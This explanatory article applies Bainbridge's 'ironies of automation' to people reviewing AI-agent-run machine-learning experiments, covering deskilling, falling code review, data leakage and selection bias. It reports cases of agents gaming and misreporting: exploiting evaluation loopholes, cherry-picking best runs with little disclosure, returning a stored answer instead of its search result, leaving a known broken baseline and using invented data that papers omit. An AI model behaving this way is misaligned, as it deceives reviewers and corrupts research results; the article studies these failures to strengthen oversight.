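# Ironies of automation in human checking of AI-run machine-learning experiments

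## What are the ironies of automation, and what is an agent-run experiment?

The ironies of automation are problems that arise when a machine takes over most of a job and a person stays on to supervise it. The name comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about the operators of industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, observed that engineers automate a process partly to get rid of human error, but that the process may then depend on its human operator more than before. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, take her word "irony" to mean a solution that enlarges the problem it addresses.

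The same arrangement has now reached machine-learning research, where AI agents (language models that write and run code over many steps) carry out experiments that people used to do. In an agent-run experiment, an agent produces most of the code, the runs and the analysis from a person's request. A reviewer, who may be the same person, then decides whether the result is reliable. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic that, as of August 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the work.

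*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) says there is emerging evidence that Bainbridge's irony applies to people who oversee AI agents in general. Whether it applies to reviewers of experiments depends on exactly what Bainbridge claimed and on what there is to check in an experiment.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to automate them away, and she saw two problems with this. First, designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating trouble. Second, designers still leave the operator with whatever tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator's job becomes an arbitrary collection of these tasks, possibly with little support.

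Most of the work automation leaves to the operator is monitoring. The operator watches the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, either calls someone more experienced or takes over. Takeover means diagnosing and correcting the problem. It requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to find the fault, and both skills fade without use.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. When manual skills go unused, the judgement of when and how much to adjust declines most, so an expert who has long been watching an automatic controller may handle the plant like a beginner. If the readings then look odd, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong.

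Diagnosis depends on knowing how the process behaves. People develop this knowledge only by trying things and seeing what happens, and they retrieve it quickly only if they use it often, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Operators also rely on a short-lived kind of knowledge that Bainbridge called working storage. This is their running picture of the plant's current state, made up of predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. Manual operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build this picture, but someone who has to step in suddenly does not have it.

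These problems matter most when the operator has to take over. Bainbridge argued that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter load than average, because something has gone wrong and the situation calls for unusual actions. But after a long spell of monitoring, the operator has less skill than before and also has to spend effort undoing clumsy corrections.

The decay in skill can stay hidden for a generation. The people who monitored automated plants in Bainbridge's day had been manual operators, and she reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations would have no chance to acquire. Deskilling usually means losing an ability because automation now does the work that exercised it, but her point also covers successors who never had the ability.

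Bainbridge thought that people could not monitor an automated system continuously, because studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm is therefore needed to detect problems, and someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators also monitor less effectively once a system has run acceptably for a long time. Later researchers call this automation complacency, which means checking a system less than its error rate warrants because it is usually right. Making operators keep a written log does not prevent this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

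The operator also has trouble checking the computer's decisions, because the computer is used to decide faster than a person and weigh more variables. The operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them. The remaining job is boring but still carries responsibility. Bainbridge knew of one plant where the night shift switched the process back to manual unless managers were present.

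### Her remedies, and what Strauch found unresolved

More than half of Bainbridge's paper concerns remedies, most of which have difficulties of their own. For monitoring, she recommended alarms, if necessary alarms on the alarms, and displays that show what the values ought to be. She argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can keep the readings normal until the fault is beyond control. Where a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. She warned against keeping operators alert by deliberately making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it.

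The simplest way to handle takeover is to avoid it, so a system that can shut down easily and at low cost should do so by itself. For a system that cannot, such as an aircraft in flight, the right response depends on how quickly the failure unfolds. A failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. In slower failures, operators can use responses they have practised on a simulator until they can carry them out without deliberation.

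Bainbridge suggested that operators could keep their skills by running the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If that suggestion is "laughable", she wrote, they must have simulators. But nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so training has to teach general strategies for solving problems. Written procedures can't cover unforeseen faults either, and she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

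She also considered having the computer assist a person who stays in control. In one study she cited, performance was worse with the computer's help because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Barry Strauch of the US National Transportation Safety Board compared the argument with the accident record. He described three airliner accidents, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, in which pilots had left airspeed to an automatic throttle and failed to notice that it was not holding the speed they had chosen. The airline in the 2013 accident had discouraged even occasional manual flying, and the industry had no standard for how much was enough. Strauch listed several problems as still open: how to keep operators vigilant and practised while they use automation, how to help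 them find the cause when several alarms sound at once, and how to train them on systems that keep gaining functions.

He also reported that accidents in aviation, refining and nuclear power had become rarer. Two or three major US airline accidents a year were not unusual around 1983, but when he wrote, there had been none with deaths since 2013. He thought better equipment, procedures, oversight and training were probably part of the reason. The ironies predict trouble when a person has to step in, which is compatible with automation making a system safer overall.

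### An agent-run experiment from request to report

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a research topic and produces a finished paper. Agents have become much more capable since then, but this early case is unusually well documented because the team released the code and wrote up both the peer reviews and its own inspection of the work.

The request was broad and consisted of the theme of a workshop on negative and unexpected results at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The system proposed about forty ideas in two batches, and the team picked three. One concerned compositional generalisation, a network's ability to handle new combinations of parts that were in its training data. The idea was to add a training penalty for large changes between the network's representations of successive symbols. Before anything has run, a person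 can make a first check of whether the question is worth asking and whether the proposed experiment would answer it.

The experiment used synthetic arithmetic expressions as its data. Machine-learning researchers divide their data into training, validation and test data. The model learns from the training data by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers fit. Researchers use the validation data, which are kept out of training, to compare versions of the model and choose one. They hold back the test data until the end, then use the model's score on them to estimate how well it performs on new problems. If the test data influence any of the earlier choices, that score will be too high. At this point, the person checking the experiment looks at how the code splits the data and whether any example appears in more than one part.

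The experimenter also needs a metric, which is the number that measures success, and a baseline, which is the existing method used for comparison. Here the metric was accuracy, the share of expressions the network got right, and the natural baseline was the same network without the penalty.

Other experiments need a more elaborate metric. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents a problem in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The team measured the "performance gap recovered":

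PGR = (method's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, and a new method gets the strong model to 75%, the PGR is 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods as baselines and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best, while the agents reached 0.97 within five days. A reviewer has to examine both numbers, because a poorly tuned baseline makes any method compared with it look better.

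The AI Scientist-v2 works in four stages. It first writes a minimal prototype and gets it to run. It then tunes the hyperparameters, which are settings that the experimenter chooses and the model does not learn, such as the number of passes over the training data. Next, it runs the main experiments. Finally, it runs ablations, removing or changing components to see which ones matter. Throughout, the system tries many variants in parallel and repairs some that crash, and a language model picks the best one to carry forward.

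At the end of each stage, the system repeats the chosen experiment with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the training examples. Comparing runs with different seeds shows how much a result depends on luck. A reviewer would want to know how many variants and seeds the agent tried, and whether the report covers all of them or only the best.

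That information is in the trace log, the record of what the agent did, including runs that its final report leaves out. For each variant, the AI Scientist-v2 stores the plan, the script, any error message, the running time, the scores and the comments of the models that judged it. Wen and colleagues think such logs benefit science, because researchers usually publish only what worked, while an agent's log also includes the failed attempts.

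Last, the system wrote the paper. The team ran the process several times for each idea and chose the best manuscript without editing it. The paper concluded that the penalty did not help much and sometimes did harm. The original idea also included tests on machine translation, but the paper reported tests only on synthetic arithmetic. So a last check is to compare the report with the request and the log.

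### Four levels of checking

"Checking" an experiment can mean at least four things, which differ in cost and in what they can uncover.

The easiest check is to read the report. Three peer reviewers at the workshop did this, knowing that some submissions might come from an AI system but not which ones. They gave the paper scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance. (The team then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand with the organisers.) The reviewers asked for a clearer justification of the penalty, more kinds of network and more tasks. The requests were sensible, but someone who has only the report depends on its wording. Yamada and colleagues noted that the paper's description could lead readers to think the penalty acted on the network's hidden state (its running memory), when the code applied it to the input embeddings (the vectors that stand for the symbols). One of the two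 published reviews contains this misreading.

A reviewer can go further and read the code. Yamada and colleagues did this and found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test sets, enough to put the results in doubt. They don't mention the overlap in their account of the peer reviews. Some researchers at AI companies report losing the habit of reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

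Rerunning means executing the same code again, with the same seed or a new one. It shows whether the code produces the reported numbers and how much they vary. It is a weak test of the code itself because it repeats any fault. For example, a rerun on the same overlapping data would give much the same score. The reviewer learns more from a rerun with a deliberate change. The paper reported 100% accuracy for one version of the network, but accuracy fell significantly when the team made the task more complex, so the perfect score had mainly reflected an easy task.

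Reimplementing an experiment means writing new code from the description of the method, often for other data or another model. A bug in the original script then cannot directly affect the new result. This kind of check usually takes the most resources, and a failure can be hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues rebuilt one of their agents' better ideas, which had reached a PGR of 0.78 on small models, in Anthropic's production training system with the model Claude Sonnet 4.0. The improvement was 0.5 points, within the range of noise. They suspected their own adaptation more than the idea, because they had tried only one simple way of eliciting the larger model's judgements. A reviewer can tell from this result that the gain did not carry over, but not whether the original finding was wrong.

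## Does an argument about control rooms apply to ML research?

Bainbridge's argument depends on conditions she found in process plants: operators monitor work they no longer do, the machine does more than anyone can check, and a failure calls for a quick takeover. Machine-learning research increasingly meets the first two conditions. It mostly lacks the time pressure, and a reviewer can rerun an experiment or look up how an agent ran it. But a flawed experiment usually just returns a plausible number, without anything like a plant's alarm to alert the reviewer.

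### From writing to approving

AI companies report that their models now write most of their code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, largely by directing Claude and reviewing what it wrote. Bodkin and colleagues cite similar claims from Google's chief executive, who put the AI-generated share of new code at 75%, and OpenAI's president, who put it at 80%.

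Anthropic has also published estimates for research and development as a whole. Bodkin and colleagues report that Claude "leads" 26% of this work and at least "collaborates" on more than 90%. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI.

All these figures are self-reported by companies that sell the tools. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity over quality, that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that the true speed-up was probably somewhat lower than its staff estimated. It also says that staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year earlier, even on open-ended tasks. That could mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes or that people look for them less. The company's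 success rates can't show which is true, because another Claude model judges whether a session succeeded.

The change may be much smaller outside these companies. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, reviewed the evidence on people working with AI and concluded that a shift towards verification and oversight was visible in experiments but barely so in labour-market data.

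Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, studied what the new job involves by watching 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. They compared what they saw with Sheridan's model of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, in which the supervisor plans, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. The developers often skipped the monitoring. While the agent ran, some planned the next task, and one mentioned watching YouTube. The developers checked the finished work in a separate review stage.

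Bainbridge's point about working storage therefore matters more here than her point about the limits of vigilance. A developer who was doing something else while the agent worked comes back without having followed what it tried and why.

The developers' manual repairs also gave them little practice in diagnosis. They typically fixed code by hand when the change was simple or when they expected that to be quicker than prompting the agent again. In Sheridan's model, the supervisor learns from each run, but some of these developers wrote the lessons into instruction files for the agent, which may improve the next run without teaching the developer much. In a Reddit discussion that Park and colleagues studied, one developer described still writing the tricky architectural parts by hand to understand what the agent was building. Most of the 19 participants worked on apps, games or websites, and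 only one was a machine-learning engineer, so their habits may not carry over to people who run experiments.

### How much people still read

Some researchers have said publicly that they or their colleagues no longer read much code. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote that he barely looks at raw code and that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research driven by models. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's model Astra to read the first one's output, although "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". Bodkin and colleagues quote both researchers. At Anthropic, one employee reported not having written any code for about five months, and another described days "where everything breaks and I don't understand why". These are a few people's impressions, so they don't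 show how common the experience is.

Reading less is partly deliberate. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption in July 2026 and wrote that Anthropic was "on step 3 and pushing toward 4". At step 3, the company relies on automatic reviews and controls on what goes into the agents, and people step in only for exceptions. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run, and Claude starts most of them. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither step includes a check that anyone understands the work.

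In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and conducted 53 interviews (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). In its own account of the study, Anthropic wrote that some employees worried about losing the deeper skills required for "both writing and critiquing code". This is very close to Bainbridge's argument, because people need these skills to supervise Claude, and relying on Claude may erode them. However, the study did not test anyone's skills.

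Bodkin and colleagues tried to measure how closely people still review code. They collected pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations with prominent AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They identified AI use by the traces that coding agents leave, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. About 17% of pull requests had such traces in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 3% in late 2025. The real share of pull requests made with AI must be higher, since many ways of using AI leave no trace.

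The team used two measures. The review rate is the share of merged pull requests that someone other than the author formally reviewed. The comment rate is the number of comments those reviewers left on specific lines, per thousand lines changed.

| Type of pull request | Review rate, early 2024 | Review rate, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
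|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | none found | 71% | none found | 1.4 |
| From very high-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

The review rate for ordinary pull requests hardly changed, but the comment rate fell by more than half. The 42 high-volume accounts each merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter, probably with some automation. Their review rate fell largely because new projects entered the sample. In repositories that were active throughout, the rate was still 44% in June 2026. The gap between pull requests with and without detected AI use also disappears when the team gives more weight to repositories with more contributors.

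Among reviewed pull requests without detected AI use, comments per line fell mostly because the changes got larger. The study's monthly totals imply that the average pull request in this group grew from about 370 changed lines in early 2024 to about 600 in June 2026, while the number of comments it received fell from about 1.45 to 1.1. The median amount of code that 337 regular contributors submitted per quarter also rose, from about 6,300 lines to 17,700.

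These numbers fit the claim that output is growing faster than the time available to read it, but they don't prove it. A reviewer can read carefully and leave no comments, and the line counts include software-generated files. The comment rate for pull requests without detected AI use had already fallen to 2.9 by October 2025, when few pull requests showed traces of agents, so something other than agents may have contributed to the decline. Open-source projects also differ from the companies' private research, and a pull request often changes software without reporting any experimental result. Bodkin and colleagues treat such measures only as a guide to where understanding may be declining, and propose audits to test that understanding directly.

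### Time, reruns and records

A plant operator may have seconds or minutes to respond to a fault, whereas a reviewer can usually put an experiment aside for a day, ask a colleague or run another test. Large training runs are an exception. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the people monitoring these runs rely on rules of thumb and have to intervene on the fly, much as an operator does.

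Engineers can now pass even this kind of emergency to an agent. In a case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one debugging setting and confirmed a fix, work that would normally take two to three days. Bainbridge's operators still had to diagnose faults themselves. Engineers who delegate the diagnosis get the fault fixed sooner, but they lose practice at the task she thought people most needed to practise.

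People may not use the time they have for review. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. A company under competitive pressure may respond by reviewing less.

The ability to rerun experiments is a larger advantage. A reviewer can change one line of code and repeat an experiment, which is impossible with a refinery fire, and with agents this takes little human time. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results when given its code and data. Anthropic reports that success on it rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But an identical rerun repeats any fault in the code, so somebody has to think of the change that would expose it. That takes knowledge of how experiments behave, which on Bainbridge's account people develop only by running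 them.

Agents also leave fuller records than people do. Chan and colleagues argue that these logs, written reasoning and intermediate outputs make agents' work easier to audit than equivalent human work. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight a research process needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by providing these records and freeing researchers' time for checking. It could widen the gap by producing more to check, leading companies to employ fewer researchers, and depriving researchers of the detailed knowledge of the code that they need to spot errors. Chan and colleagues don't estimate which effects are larger, but they warn that researchers may spend the freed time on making AI systems more capable instead.

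A record is useful only if someone can follow it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce long, dense records faster than people can review them, and spread the details across components that may change or disappear. An agent's account of its own work can also be misleading.

A laboratory can correct a result months later because the work stays on record, whereas a control-room operator can't undo an explosion. But delay makes the correction more expensive. Bodkin and colleagues note that a company may have to retrain a model affected by a flaw in research code, and that it may be unable to detect the flaw at all.

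### Experiments without alarms

Alarms in a plant work because engineers know what range the temperature or pressure should stay within. Researchers run an experiment because they don't know what the result will be, so they often have no such range to compare it with. They will notice if the code crashes, but faulty code that runs to the end produces a number that looks normal. For example, the overlap between training and test data in the AI Scientist-v2 paper did not stop the experiment.

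Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A team's automated system trains many versions of a model, combines each version's test results into one score and passes the best version to other teams. The team leader believes that the system excludes any run that stops early, but the code fills in the missing results with the median from the completed runs, so an unfinished run could get the best score without completing every test. The automated tests pass, and someone has reviewed every change. The fault is discovered only when an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and then asks to see that part of the code.

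An agent may also remove the few warnings there are. In Bainbridge's paper, an automatic controller hides a growing fault by compensating for it. Similarly, an agent that repairs a script until it runs removes the error messages, but one of the repairs may have changed what the experiment measures.

A plant operator who hears an alarm knows it is time to take over but may lack the skill to do it. A reviewer of ML experiments has no such alarm and may never find out that an experiment needs correcting, so the most important skill is recognising when a good-looking result is wrong. Some evidence suggests that automation affects this kind of judgement more than manual skill. Margondai and colleagues call aviation the best-established example of skill loss and cite a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots' manual skills had stayed largely intact while their awareness of the situation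 and their ability to diagnose failures had declined.

### Whether the design of agents makes oversight worse

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies build and deploy agents adds to the problem. Developers judge agents mainly by speed, accuracy and throughput, and leave oversight to users who are also trying to get their own work done. Agents ask for approval so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The interfaces present the agent's activity in whatever form suits the agent and do little to help a person keep track of it. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers took shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent would do what its plan said and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

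Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies commonly train models on human feedback, and a tired overseer may approve work because it reads fluently. If training counts such approvals as successes, later models may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful checking even less likely. In research, agents would get better at writing reports that reviewers accept, whether or not the experiments are sound. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

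Critics could object that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise during a long plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The contrast with search engines is weaker for experiments, because the reviewer receives a finished result to evaluate. Research on calculators also gives the objection some support. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. They leave open whether generative AI will be different, since it takes over composing ideas as well as calculating.

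Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that people need critical judgement to use an explanation, which may itself be wrong or bias the reader. Better tools also can't make up for a reviewer's fatigue after a long session or lack of the right expertise. Still, tools may help more with experiments than with live supervision, because some checks need little human attention. For instance, software can search for examples that appear in both the training and test data.

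The last objection Mitchell and colleagues consider is that people won't need to oversee agents once the agents are well aligned. They answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human preferences can't provide those advances if the people giving the feedback have stopped checking carefully. The objection is especially weak when the agents are doing alignment research, because reviewers would need to check that research before relying on it to show that oversight was no longer necessary.

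## Which flaws must a reviewer catch, and why do they look like good results?

The flaws that reach a reviewer are more likely to have raised a score than lowered it. Whoever ran the experiment usually looks for a bug when the result is disappointing, but has less reason to look when it is good. Agents that try many variants and keep the best one add to this effect, because a variant that scores well through a fault can beat one that works properly. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) provides some evidence from AI development tasks. It used a language model to classify 252 of the agents' best solutions, and after manual review only three still counted as new approaches. Agents that departed from standard techniques were more likely to have exploited a loophole in the evaluation than to have found a valid new method.

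### Data leakage

Data leakage happens when information from the test data, or information that would be unavailable in real use, reaches the model during training or selection. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sorted the cases they found into eight types.

| Type of leakage | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| No test set | The researcher scores the model on the data it learned from |
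| Joint preprocessing | A step such as filling in missing values uses the training and test data together |
| Joint feature selection | The researcher picks the model's inputs using the test data as well |
| Duplicates | The same example is in both the training and the test data |
| Illegitimate features | An input gives away the answer or would be unknown in real use |
| Temporal leakage | The model trains on data from after the events it has to predict |
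| Dependent samples | Training and test examples come from the same source, such as one patient |
| Biased test sample | The test data leave out hard cases or cover only one place |

Duplicates are the easiest type to put into numbers. Suppose that 15% of the test items also occur in the training data. The model has seen those answers and gets 98% of them right, but it gets only 80% of the new items right. The report will give the average:

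0.15 × 98% + 0.85 × 80% = 14.7% + 68.0% = 82.7%

The model's accuracy on new problems is 80%, so the reported 82.7% is 2.7 points too high, but nothing about it looks wrong. With an overlap of 57%, which the AI Scientist-v2's developers found in their system's paper, the same two accuracies would produce a score of about 90%.

Comparing the model with a baseline on the same data may not cancel the error. If a simpler baseline also gets 80% of the new items right but has memorized only 90% of the repeated ones, it scores 81.5%. The larger model then appears 1.2 points better, although the two are equally good on new items.

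Preprocessing can cause leakage even when the code splits the data into training and test sets. For example, a researcher with few examples of a rare disease may copy them so that the model sees the disease more often. If the code makes the copies before splitting the data, some copies end up in the training set and others in the test set. Splitting first prevents this. A reviewer who only checks that the code splits the data will miss the problem.

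Illegitimate features are harder to see in code because recognising them requires knowledge of the subject. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure. This information would not be available for a new patient, and if it were, the prediction would be trivial.

An agent can also find the answer in the instructions. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to learn to solve differential equations from training examples. For one equation, the task's documentation happened to state the exact solution. The agent submitted that solution without opening the training data or fitting a model, and the error was close to zero.

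Kapoor and Narayanan's study of civil-war prediction shows how leakage can create a finding. They examined 12 papers with complete public code and data and found errors in four, which were the only ones claiming that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Three had filled in missing values incorrectly, and the fourth had used inputs that stood in for the outcome. After the errors were corrected, the advantage disappeared in three papers and fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in one, measured by AUC, which reflects how well a model ranks cases in which war broke out above the others. All four papers had appeared in leading political science journals, and nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers alone.

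In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers in 17 fields that were affected by leakage. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* gives the latest count, from May 2024, as 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 publications that reported such errors. The proportion of affected papers varies widely between reviews. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers, while a medical review found them in 3 of 15. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan call the total a vast underestimate, and most of the reviews had checked only the papers' text, not their code. Leakage can also go unnoticed in widely read papers. According to *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* had over 600 citations before anyone discovered its leakage.

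These counts cover sciences that use machine learning as a tool and leave out research on machine-learning methods themselves, the subject of many agent-run experiments. They show that trained researchers and peer reviewers can miss leakage, but they don't measure how often agents cause it.

### Selection on test scores and weak baselines

A score can also be too high when the code is correct and the data are clean. Suppose an agent tries 20 methods that are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores each one on 1,000 test items. The scores will differ by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of these chance differences, is

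√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points.

Each method will score 80% on average. But if the scores vary independently, the highest of 20 will be about 1.87 standard errors above that average. With a standard error of 1.26 points, that is about 2.4 points. The agent will therefore typically report a best method with about 82.4% accuracy, even though that method is no better than the other 19. The excess is about 1.5 points for the best of 5 methods and 3.2 points for the best of 100.

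An agent usually scores all its methods on the same test items. The methods tend to fail on the same hard items, so their scores rise and fall together and the best one stands out less. If half of the variance in the scores is shared by all 20 methods, the expected excess falls from 2.4 to about 1.7 points.

An agent can also get another chance at a good result by changing only the random seed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, lists unreported variation between seeds and settings among the causes of results that look good but do not hold up, and notes that publishing the code and data does not by itself reveal this variation.

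By the same arithmetic, a tuned method can appear to beat an equally accurate baseline that hasn't been tuned. Suppose the 20 methods are 20 settings of one new method, and the baseline, also with a true accuracy of 80%, runs once with its default settings. On average, the baseline will score 80% and the best setting of the new method 82.4%. If the baseline also had 20 attempts, the expected difference would be zero.

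Scoring the winner on fresh data removes this luck but doesn't make the comparison fair, because settings also affect how good a method really is. Suppose the true accuracy of different settings varies with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. By the same calculation, the best of 20 settings is then about 2.4 points better than an average one, and this gain will show up on any test set. But the baseline might have gained as much from the same amount of tuning. To judge the comparison, a reviewer needs to know how many attempts each method had.

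Recent agents do select results in this way. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) summarises a case from InnovationEval, a test of research agents by the research organisation Epoch AI. The agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the selection that the task did not allow.

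*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, similarly found that the agents' gains shrank by two thirds when solutions tuned on one year's data were tested on a later year's. The highest-scoring runs were also more likely than other runs to have broken the task's rules. The study concludes that someone should audit the runs before ranking them, because the top-scoring run tends to be one that broke the rules.

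A baseline may also be broken or missing. In a run that Fei and colleagues describe, an agent forecasting the energy load of heating and cooling systems noticed that its baseline was broken. The fix was one line of code, but the agent didn't make it and opened its abstract with the wrong claim. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers examine student projects that fitted models to time-series data. In about 13 of the 16 projects from one semester, an AI reviewer with a checklist reported that the students had not compared their model with a simple statistical one. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether the complicated model achieved anything.

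### The wrong metric and the wrong quantity

Sometimes a reported number is correct but measures the wrong thing. If 95% of the cases in a dataset belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class is 95% accurate even though it has learned nothing useful. Kapoor and Narayanan found problems with the choice of metric in four of the 22 publications they used for their first count.

An agent may also replace the metric it was asked to use with one that is easier to improve. Every line of the report can then be correct, even though the report doesn't answer the original question.

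Code can also compute something other than what its variable names and the report suggest. Lee and colleagues give examples that an AI reviewer found in the student projects. In one kind of error, the code for a disease model used the number of people who had recovered as the number of new infections. Recoveries follow infections, so the resulting curve could still look like an epidemic. In another, the students meant to measure how well their model fitted the real observations, but the code used data simulated from a model instead. Neither error stopped the program, and the second still produced a measure of fit.

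Fei and colleagues found a more elaborate case in a task on correcting errors in quantum computers. The agent had to search for the arrangement that produced the fewest errors. Its program contained a working search, but it returned an answer stored in the code unless someone changed a setting, which the evaluation never did. The agent had disclosed this in the program's documentation, and an earlier search had probably produced the stored answer. A reviewer who confirmed that the search code existed and was correct would still have missed that it did not produce the submitted result.

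### A controlled test of two AI scientist systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two AI scientist systems from 2025, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist-v2, for these kinds of errors. Agent Laboratory can work with or without human feedback. The AI Scientist-v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, an OpenAI model that later models have far surpassed.

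The team invented a task so that it could not have appeared in the models' training data. Each example is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to develop a method for predicting the labels. Because the team controlled the rules and the data, it could design a separate test for each flaw.

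The first trap concerned the choice of benchmarks, the datasets used to measure a method. The systems had to choose four of 20 datasets, which the team had given random names to hide their difficulty. Each dataset came with the best score that earlier methods had supposedly reached, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist-v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest fifth of the datasets. When the team removed the earlier scores, that share fell to 18%, about what random choice would give. The scores had evidently steered the system towards datasets where high accuracy was easier to reach.

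To test for leakage, the team flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A method that learns the true rule will disagree with the flipped labels, so it should score at most about 80% or 70%. A clearly higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. The team ran each system 20 times and found no case of this. But the systems sometimes replaced the data they had been given. Agent Laboratory used only part of the dataset in one run and made up data in another, and neither paper mentioned it. The AI Scientist-v2 used partial or invented data in five runs, three of which reported 100% accuracy. Its papers sometimes left this out too. A reader of such a paper would see a perfect score on what seemed to be the requested test.

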